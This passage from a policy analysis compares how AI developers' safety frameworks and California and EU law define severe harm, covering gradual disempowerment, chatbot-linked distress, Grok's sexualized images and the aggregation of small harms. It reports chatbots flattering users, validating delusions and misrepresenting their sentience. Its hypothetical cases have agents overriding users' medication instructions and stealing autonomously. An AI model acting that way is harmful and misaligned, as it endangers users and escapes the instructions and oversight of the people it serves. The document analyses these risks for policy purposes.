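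Google DeepMind followed in September by announcing a capability threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The threshold applies only if the misuse would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", and Google still describes it as exploratory.

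OpenAI restored manipulation as a category in its governance framework of May 2026, probably because of the European rules, since SB 53 doesn't list it as a cause. OpenAI defines the risk to include influence operations and election interference. It describes three tiers of capability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but has no developed tiers for manipulation, and so no threshold that a model could cross. Instead, it includes a short paragraph saying that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

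It is becoming clearer whether manipulation can be measured well enough to set a threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) described a method in which researchers record people's attitudes on a topic and then randomly assign them to three groups. One group gets no AI, one talks to a model with explicit steering, and one talks to a model without it. The researchers then measure attitudes again and test the participants' behavior. They assess both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries.

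OpenAI uses quizzes about faulty laboratory protocols to decide when its biology safeguards apply, though a good score is only a rough substitute for evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A change of opinion in an experiment is a similarly rough substitute for evidence that a model could help someone steal an election. If such substitutes are acceptable in biology, it's not obvious why they should be unacceptable for elections.

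### Harms that build up slowly

Some researchers worry about harms that, unlike a swung election, do not happen on a particular day but could still end in catastrophe.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk arises from a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock.

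In Kasirzadeh's account, the smaller harms include manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, declining trust, economic instability and violations of rights. None of them would end civilization alone, but they make one another worse. People who no longer trust the news are easier to manipulate, for example, and a government facing an economic crisis has less money to repair insecure infrastructure. Eventually a shock such as a large cyberattack on power grids, which a healthier society would have survived, causes a collapse.

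An investigator who looked only at the final attack would miss most of what caused it. A severity threshold applied to each harm separately has the same problem, because every harm before the last might fall below it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slow route without any collapse. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People can also steer these systems directly, by voting or choosing what to buy.
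2. AI could become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition pushes everyone to make the substitution. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less to fear from a general strike.
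5. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in the others. For instance, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws may speed up automation.
6. People may eventually lose so much influence that they can't get it back, even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

The argument depends heavily on step 4, and there is some evidence for it. Governments that live off oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and a common explanation is that they don't need their citizens' taxes. Political scientists dispute how strong this effect is, and Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, is a well-known exception. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a loss of economic leverage, at least for some decades.

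Critics can also dispute step 6. People would still own the companies and hold the votes, and loyal, honest AI systems could warn them what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that ownership and votes only matter while institutions enforce them, and that a warning doesn't help people if competition keeps them from acting on it. For example, a company whose AI adviser warned against replacing its staff would still face competitors that had replaced theirs.

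The argument is theoretical, and nobody can put a reliable probability on it. But each step is at least possible, and the first few extend what companies and governments already do.

### Which conditions slow harms fail

A permanent loss of human control over the future would be worse than anything in OpenAI's definition, even if no one died from it for some time, so its size isn't what would keep it from qualifying. The dollar figure could be misleading, though, because the economy might grow quickly while control was being lost and afterward.

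Gradual disempowerment would arguably also be net new, since no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every role at once. A developer that compared each model with the previous one might disagree, because no single release would change much.

The plausibility condition is harder to meet. Kulveit and colleagues describe a causal path, but it runs through millions of decisions by employers, voters and officials. Meta also wants a scenario that testers can simulate, but they cannot simulate a society in a laboratory.

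Loss of human influence most clearly fails the measurability condition. OpenAI's tests examine what a model can do, but whether people lose influence depends on how widely they use such models, who owns them and how governments respond. The same model could be harmless in one country and reduce people's influence in another, and testing the model alone would not show the difference.

Meta comes close to including such a harm. It describes how oversight could gradually erode, inside a company or throughout society, as people rely on AI for supervision, lose their own skills, and become unable to intervene when a system malfunctions. But Meta lists this scenario among its emerging risks, which it says need new kinds of evaluation and monitoring before they can be part of the framework proper.

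### Whether slow harms leave time to respond

Slow harms seem to fail a speed condition by definition, and there is a sensible argument for leaving them out on that ground. If a harm takes twenty years to develop, people can see it coming and pass laws against it. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987, before the worst damage occurred. An engineered virus would not allow thirteen years for a response, so it makes sense for developers to concentrate on dangers that would leave everyone else no time to act.

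Google makes a version of this argument about manipulation, recommending against the most costly security measures partly because the harm would have a "lower velocity" and society could defend itself.

The argument works well for harms that people notice and can reverse, but people might neither notice gradual disempowerment nor be able to reverse it. Every step could look like ordinary progress, with cheaper products and better services, while the strikes, taxes and votes that people would use to reverse it were becoming less effective. By the time most people agreed there was a problem, they might have lost the power to fix it, in which case twenty years of warning would be much less useful than it sounds.

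OpenAI's condition allows for this, because a harm can qualify if it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Disempowerment meets that test if the outcome is defined as the point after which people can't regain their influence, but not if it is defined as the first stage, in which companies replace some of their staff. Governments can still respond to that stage with taxes or new laws.

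OpenAI has already made the more generous choice for AI self-improvement. The company tracks this risk because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be "potentially irremediable", even though it calls the acceleration hard to track and its consequences hard to predict. Faster research doesn't directly kill anyone, but if it outran the company's oversight, other harms would be harder to prevent.

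Meta reasons in much the same way about loss of control. It tracks the failure of controls, such as the ability to evaluate a model before release, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result, without trying to list the disasters that might follow. Someone could apply this approach to slow harms by tracking whether people are losing the means to correct them.

OpenAI can watch its own researchers and Meta can test its own monitoring systems, but no company can observe how much influence citizens still have over their governments. The difficulty of measuring disempowerment is therefore a better reason than its speed for leaving it out of a company's framework today, though that difficulty could disappear as research improves.

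Even with better tests, a safety framework would not be the right tool for every slow harm. If one company held back a model, its competitors would go on automating jobs, so OpenAI has a point that some problems need a response from society. That is a weaker reason for a company not to look for these harms, because it can see how people use its models and governments mostly can't. Google's treatment of manipulation is a reasonable compromise. Google counts the slowness of the harm as grounds for lighter security, but it still has a threshold and has to check whether a model has reached it.

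## Harms below the thresholds and who deals with them

OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their users' conversations for harms that their safety frameworks leave out. Outside researchers, who mostly can't see those conversations, have counted such harms in surveys, news reports and public posts. Some of the totals are very large, but several count people in distress rather than people whom a model harmed. Someone who shows signs of psychosis while using a chatbot might have become ill without it.

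### Distress among ChatGPT users

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show signs of three problems in a given week. The last column of the table converts each rate to a number of people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
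|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because some users show more than one sign. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly applies the 0.07% rate to psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation combined, which leaves out more than half of the people in the second row.

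OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. The main difficulty is that the signs are rare. Suppose 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 other users, that adds about 300 people, and the estimate becomes 700 in a million, or 0.07%. Three in seven of the people flagged would then be false alarms, even though the system correctly classified 99.97% of unaffected users.

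Even a perfect count would measure users' distress, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. Suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and about one in twenty American adults reports serious ones in a given year. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct illness, adds that OpenAI's figure can't distinguish psychosis from delusions associated with AI. To find an effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use ChatGPT develop the same signs, which OpenAI's post doesn't report.

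OpenAI's tests of its models' replies are better evidence of the company's own contribution to these harms. For each problem, OpenAI scored replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations against the behavior it wants. On psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met that standard 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. The score rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

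OpenAI picked conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the 27% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled most ordinary conversations about mental health. The company estimates that poor replies fell by 65% to 80% in real use, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how common poor replies still are.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but the company gave no new rates of distress.

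### What chatbots did in the conversations

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues at King's College London, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected the accounts. Clinicians found delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. More than half of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, about one in six mentioned a lost job, and four described a death by suicide.

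Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, and nobody verified the accounts. The clinicians also agreed only moderately about which ones described delusions. The study therefore can't show how common such harm is, or that chatbots caused it. The timing is weak evidence that they did. Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, and in April OpenAI had acknowledged that an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and the group began collecting accounts that August, when people would have remembered cases from the previous few months most easily.

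Researchers can use chat logs to check what the model wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded conversations from users who reported psychological harm. Every user had received messages in which a chatbot professed romantic love or strong friendship, and messages in which one misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with such messages ran about twice as long, although longer conversations leave more room for them to appear. The study also found many instances of chatbots facilitating suicidal or violent ideas. The logs don't establish how these users would have fared otherwise, but they show behavior that a developer could test for and correct.

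Anthropic's study covers ordinary users as well as those who complained. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person holds false beliefs about reality, or makes judgments or acts in ways that aren't true to their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The researchers then read summaries of groups of conversations, which protected users' privacy.

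The study separates potential harm from actual harm. If Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot, the conversation has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, even if the user never acts on the belief. The study found severe potential for this kind of distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the conversation showed signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

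| Actual harm | Share of conversations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 0.048% | 0.045–0.052% | 720 |
| Actions against the user's own values | 0.018% | 0.016–0.021% | 270 |
| Distorted value judgments | None found | – | 0 |

Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those with distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

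The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, not the larger uncertainty about whether a model can recognize harm from a transcript. Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so. The classifier could also overcount harm by taking exaggeration or role-play literally. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level on the four-level scale can separate moderate from severe.

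Even at Claude's low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' view of reality. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't establish why. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models simply to please people could make the problem worse.

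### Images, children and fraud

The model's part in the harm is much clearer when a chatbot publishes a sexualized picture of a real person without their consent. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Genevieve Oh, a researcher cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period. Gomez and colleagues treat this rate as the peak, but a longer count implies a higher average. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images,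 checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of all the images posted were sexualized images of women. That is an average of about 8,300 an hour.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualized images from a random sample of 20,000 images. Its total is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear, which probably includes some pictures nobody would object to. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall. Because that estimate is based on so few images, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

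Sexualization is also the most common specific harm in a broader study of AI incidents involving children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed minors or plausibly could have. They coded each incident for the type of harm and the failure that most directly caused it. They found 316 incidents of sexualization, 131 of sexual exploitation and 69 of self-harm.

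The researchers blamed the model's own behavior in only 196 incidents. In 779, the main failure was in how people had designed, deployed or governed the product. For instance, Snap added the chatbot My AI to an app that many minors use, and the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. People can also make a model's error much worse. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers count this as a model failure, but the mistake was ordinary and became serious because nobody checked before the police responded.

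The total of 1,331 is a count of reports and doesn't show how common these harms are. Journalists are more likely to hear about fake nudes spreading through a school than about a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot. The researchers' agreement on the type of failure also supports only tentative conclusions.

AI's contribution to fraud is even harder to measure. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, but that total doesn't show how much AI contributed, and victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them. In one case that year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of colleagues.

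### Why the definitions leave these harms out

| Harm | OpenAI's definition of severe harm | California's definition of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots | Documented deaths are far below thousands | Separate incidents; encouraging a user's delusions isn't a listed cause |
| Distorted beliefs and regretted decisions | Few deaths or grave injuries, and losses that nobody has priced | Mostly no serious injury or property damage |
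| Sexualized images | Humiliation is neither a grave injury nor an economic loss | Not a listed crime, and a person requests each image |
| Harms to children | Mostly psychological or to dignity | Separate incidents, many without a frontier model |
| AI-assisted fraud | Losses known to involve AI are far below hundreds of billions of dollars | Separate thefts, usually directed by a person |

Lowering the number of deaths required to meet the threshold would bring in few of these harms, because most of them aren't deaths. Gomez and colleagues encountered this problem when they rated the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots on a five-level severity scale. Both reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, because the descriptions of the upper levels don't include distress, dependence or loss of dignity. Europe's definition of systemic risk covers more of these harms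 because it includes effects on public health and fundamental rights.

### The rules that apply instead

Companies address many of these harms with their own rules. Usage policies prohibit certain uses of a model, and a company can ban customers who break them. Other rules cover how the model itself should behave. OpenAI publishes these in a document called the Model Spec, which it revised in 2025 to state more explicitly that models should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs linked to mental distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which already included suicide and self-harm.

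Governments rely on laws that mostly predate the current models. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and X has published three annual reports under it. None of them assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. The European Commission is investigating.

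According to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, the Online Safety Act doesn't let Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, extend its investigation of X to xAI, the company that makes Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January and was still open at its last update, on 14 October. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom narrowed the case that day to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. In July, Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

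American states have turned to consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered children and misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The states say OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its protections for young users lead the industry and that no system is perfect. It also notes that a similar strategy won $942 million from Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states filed separately, though their suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Eight courts could therefore rule differently.

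Families are also suing. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases on 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that it is still an open question whether the law can hold a developer responsible for a user's suicide. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court.

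Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). The text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) prohibits "placing on the market" such a system as well as using it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies therefore have to deal with the problem before release, and the ban doesn't require a minimum number of victims. However, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites remained accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

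### How these rules compare with a safety framework

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What the public can see | Can it hold back a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company, and California's attorney general if the company published it under SB 53 | Thresholds and many test results | Yes, until the company judges its safeguards sufficient |
| Usage policy | The company, against its customers | The rules and some cases | No |
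| Model behavior rules and product tests | The company | The rules and some scores | OpenAI has published no minimum score |
| Consumer and online safety law | Regulators and attorneys general | Complaints and decisions | Rarely, because most cases begin after harm |
| Private lawsuit | Victims and their families | Court filings | Only if a court orders it |
| EU ban on nudification | Regulators | The law and any penalties | Yes |

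Laws are generally more binding than safety frameworks, but they tend to apply later. By the time eight states sued OpenAI, the company had already replaced the models behind many of the complaints. A framework applies before release, though the company usually judges its own compliance.

OpenAI also runs its product tests before release and publishes scores from them, much as it does for biology. It has promised to put specific safeguards in place before outsiders can use a model that crosses the High threshold in biology, but has made no comparable public promise about a model that scores 27% on conversations with delusional users. Staff may well refuse to release such a model, but outsiders can't hold OpenAI to a standard it hasn't published.

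### Should frameworks cover these harms?

OpenAI sets a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, far more than anyone has documented from chatbots. Companies can also act on some smaller harms after they appear. X restricted Grok's image tool within about ten days, and OpenAI improved its chatbot's replies to distressed users within a few months, but nobody could recall an engineered virus after its release.

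People who want a wider scope can answer that the argument from proportion compares a guess about pandemics with an undercount of everything else. Nobody knows how many of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week come to harm because of a chatbot's poor reply. One in a million would mean about one death, and one in a thousand would mean 1,200. Chatbots may also prevent some suicides by sending people to a crisis line, so their net effect could be positive. The argument is sound, but nobody has the numbers to apply it. A quick fix also can't reverse deaths or delete the pictures that a girl's classmates have already saved.

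Another argument for a narrow scope is that a framework needs measurable tests. That argument has become less convincing since OpenAI built tests for psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. Clinicians who graded the replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This isn't ideal, but the biology tests are also imperfect, since they are only rough substitutes for real attacks. Slow harms remain difficult to test for. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, and argue that in such a case no single message has to break a rule. OpenAI has begun to test long conversations, but a test can hardly reproduce months of attachment.

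Some good evidence supports the claim that other bodies are better placed to deal with these harms. Most of the failures in the children's study happened outside the model, where a school, an app store or a regulator could have stepped in. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend product rules, such as turning off intimate role-play and realistic editing of real people's photographs by default for minors. A capability threshold would be a poor way to set such rules.

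But the other bodies have so far handled Grok poorly. X left Grok out of its risk reports, and Ofcom couldn't investigate the company that makes it. Developers also hold most of the evidence. A court sees the conversations of the families who sue, while Anthropic was able to examine 1.5 million in a single study. Supporters of narrow frameworks can best reply that governments should fix those gaps directly, as the EU has tried to with its ban, because voluntary promises would do little to restrain a company that doesn't care. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a company with so few safety staff probably wouldn't write itself a demanding framework.

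A wider scope could also keep the word "safety" from coming to mean only the prevention of catastrophe. If a company's main safety document covers only catastrophes, the company can fully comply with it and call its model safe while the model encourages a teenager's delusions. OpenAI can fairly reply that its framework refers smaller harms to other work, much of which it publishes. The confusion would matter less if OpenAI made equally firm commitments in those other documents.

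The strongest case for a wider definition therefore concerns release conditions, but defenders of a narrow one have a good practical objection. Any model with 900 million users will talk to some people in crisis every week, so a rule that forbade release while users were in distress would forbid every release. Requiring a minimum score of 95% on the psychosis and suicide tests would have blocked OpenAI's October 2025 model, which scored 92% and 91%, and left in service the August version, which scored 27% on the psychosis test. Holding back a new model makes sense when the danger comes from its new abilities, but a new model often corrects the bad conduct of the one it replaces.

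A company could get around this by promising that no new model will do significantly worse than the one it replaces, and publishing the scores. That promise would have allowed the October update, but it might have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 if OpenAI had tested for sycophancy at the time. The company could include the promise in its product testing rules without changing the definition of severe harm.

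## Whether many small incidents can add up to an obligation

Aggregation means adding up the harm of separate incidents before comparing the total with a threshold. California's SB 53 excludes it by requiring the deaths or damage counted toward the threshold to come from one incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to allow aggregation, but its thresholds are so high that few totals would reach them. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the wording most favorable to aggregation.

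Four hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In each, agents built on one company's frontier model cause harm without human supervision.

| Case | What happens | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | An agent shuts down a hospital network's computers, and 60 patients die that night | 60 deaths |
| Separate deaths | Over a year, agents that manage patients' medication at home override their users' instructions 60 times, and one patient dies each time | 60 deaths |
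| Weekend break-ins | An agent finds one flaw in a piece of accounting software and uses it to steal $600,000 from each of 2,000 firms in a weekend | $1.2 billion |
| Small thefts | Over a year, agents told only to make money trick 100,000 people out of $12,000 each | $1.2 billion |

The hospital attack causes as many deaths as the separate incidents combined, and the break-ins cost as much as the small thefts combined. If a definition covers only one case in a pair, the reason is how the harm is divided among incidents or what kind of act caused it.

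### One incident at a time in California

The hospital attack clearly meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it kills more than 50 people and an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the causes the law lists.

The small thefts almost certainly don't meet SB 53's definition. Their total is above $1 billion, and SB 53 also lists their cause, "theft by false pretense". But each theft is only about 1/83,000 of the $1 billion threshold, and it would be odd to call a year of unconnected thefts from 100,000 people a single incident.

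The weekend break-ins are harder to classify because SB 53 doesn't define "incident". One agent used one flaw in one weekend, and people usually call a campaign like that one attack, as they do with NotPetya. But each of the 2,000 break-ins had a different victim, and a prosecutor could charge a human hacker separately for each.

Two details in the enacted text, as archived by AGORA, are weak evidence on this question. The incident has to involve "a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which makes the model's conduct more important than the number of victims. The state's form for reporting a critical safety incident must also include "the date", which suggests an event at a particular time, and a weekend fits that better than a year.

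The bill's history supports a narrower reading. The July 2025 draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and legislators deleted everything after "incident". A court could infer that they wanted to exclude campaigns made up of many crimes. The break-ins probably still count as one incident, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

Even then, the $1.2 billion would have to be damage to or loss of property. If $200 million of it were lost business instead, the break-ins would not meet the threshold, because exactly $1 billion would remain and the threshold is more than $1 billion.

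The separate deaths seem to come from separate incidents, even though the company released only one faulty model. The incident in SB 53 is something the model does, and here agents did it on 60 occasions in 60 homes. The deaths therefore don't add up to a catastrophe under the law, but each could still create duties for the developer. SB 53 requires developers to report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. If an agent that overrides its user's instructions is out of control (another term the law leaves undefined), the developer has to report each death.

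The Office of Emergency Services could then receive 60 reports about the same fault. The office will add up such incidents in its yearly public report, but the total, however large, creates no new duty for the developer.

The small thefts would probably lead to no reports, because a loss of control that only costs people money isn't reportable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments to the bill as limiting some kinds of report to incidents that "actually result in harm". A theft of $12,000 is harm in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't qualify because it isn't bodily injury.

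### SB 1047 and the "series of cyberattacks"

SB 1047 had a lower amount, $500 million, and for a time it expressly allowed some damage to be added up across related incidents. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists four kinds of "critical harm". Only the description of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure includes damage that occurs "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents".

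The phrase was gone by the time the bill passed in August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines critical harm as follows:

- **Weapons:** someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. The text doesn't mention multiple attacks.
- **Cyberattacks:** mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, which a model either conducts or gives precise instructions for.
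- **Autonomous crime:** the same amounts of harm from a model "engaging in conduct" with limited human oversight that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime has to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
- **Other grave harms** to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Only the clause on cyberattacks clearly allows harms to be added together, and it probably wouldn't cover the weekend break-ins. At $600,000 each, at least 834 of the 2,000 companies would have to be critical infrastructure to reach the threshold, and most companies that use accounting software aren't.

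The clause on autonomous crime is more useful because it doesn't mention an incident or a period, and "conduct" can easily describe a year of stealing. Both the break-ins and the small thefts would probably have met it, since each total is more than twice $500 million. A company's lawyer would reply that the drafters must have meant a single act in this clause, because they wrote "series" in the one before it and left it out here. Courts often take that kind of argument seriously, but it seems weaker here than the plain meaning of "conduct".

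Separate deaths are less certain to count as "mass casualties". The bill doesn't define the phrase, and emergency services generally use it for a single event that overwhelms local hospitals, which sixty deaths in sixty homes over a year would not do.

Aggregation would also have mattered more under SB 1047 than under SB 53, because SB 1047 would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and SB 53 has no such ban. Under SB 1047, a developer might have had to estimate before release how much its model would steal in total.

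SB 1047 also treated early warnings differently. It would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". A developer might therefore have had to report the first time a medication agent overrode its instructions, before anyone died.

### Volume in OpenAI's framework

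None of the four cases comes close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Sixty deaths are far fewer than thousands, and $1.2 billion is less than 1% of $200 billion. But the definition includes no limit to a single event or period, so whether larger totals meet it may depend on whether harm from separate incidents can be added together.

The rest of the Preparedness Framework suggests that many smaller incidents can together count as severe harm. For each capability threshold, OpenAI describes an "associated risk of severe harm". For the High threshold in cybersecurity, the risk is that a model will upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". It would take about twenty attacks as costly as NotPetya to reach $200 billion, so more attacks of the existing kind could reach that figure only if their costs are added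 together. The High threshold in biology similarly refers to the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, although a single attack could kill thousands.

OpenAI is most explicit about harms adding up when it defines "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", a model's ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". The small thefts fit this description well, apart from their size. At $12,000 each, it would take nearly 17 million of them to reach $200 billion. OpenAI also doesn't track this risk yet, and lists it only as a Research Category. If a model had the ability, OpenAI's listed response is to make it a Tracked Category.

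OpenAI's condition on speed makes it hard to count many small incidents as one catastrophic harm. If twenty attacks happen over two years, each victim suffers a loss immediately, but the combined harm doesn't occur at any single moment. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity, so it presumably doesn't apply the condition that strictly.

OpenAI thus seems to add up small harms when it forecasts what a model might do, but it has no procedure for adding up the harms a model has already caused. A model able to carry out the weekend break-ins would probably count as High, because it can find and exploit important software flaws automatically. It would need safeguards before release even if it had never attacked anyone. But 100,000 thefts by ordinary trickery would not put a model over any threshold.

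OpenAI's governance framework repeats the law's single-incident rule, but it defines systemic risk as "including" harm above 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. Because of the word "including", the company could treat a year of small thefts as a systemic risk without changing the text, though nothing obliges it to.

### Two ways to read "expected harm"

Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold from version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 2025. The threshold applies when a model gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google has since moved to version 3.1.

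Expected harm is a sum by definition, so the obvious reading is that small harms count toward it. If a model is certain to cause 100,000 extra thefts of $12,000 each, it adds $1.2 billion in expected harm. A model that creates a 1-in-100 chance of a single $120 billion theft adds the same amount.

But "at severe scale" might instead describe the individual attacks. Google would then count only the harm expected from attacks that are each severe, which would exclude the small thefts. The words "high impact" make this reading more plausible, since a $12,000 theft is not a high-impact attack by most standards. Google also doesn't say how much harm is severe, so even on the first reading, it is unclear whether $1.2 billion would be enough.

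The table gives the most likely answer for each case.

| Case | SB 53 | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | OpenAI's severe harm | Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | Yes | Probably, though "mass casualties" has no number | No | Unclear, since "severe" has no number |
| Separate deaths | No, but each death may be reportable | Unclear | No | No, because there is no cyberattack |
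| Weekend break-ins | Probably, if most of the loss is property | Probably, as autonomous crime | No | Unclear, for lack of a number |
| Small thefts | Almost certainly not | Probably, as autonomous crime | No | Only if petty thefts count as high impact |

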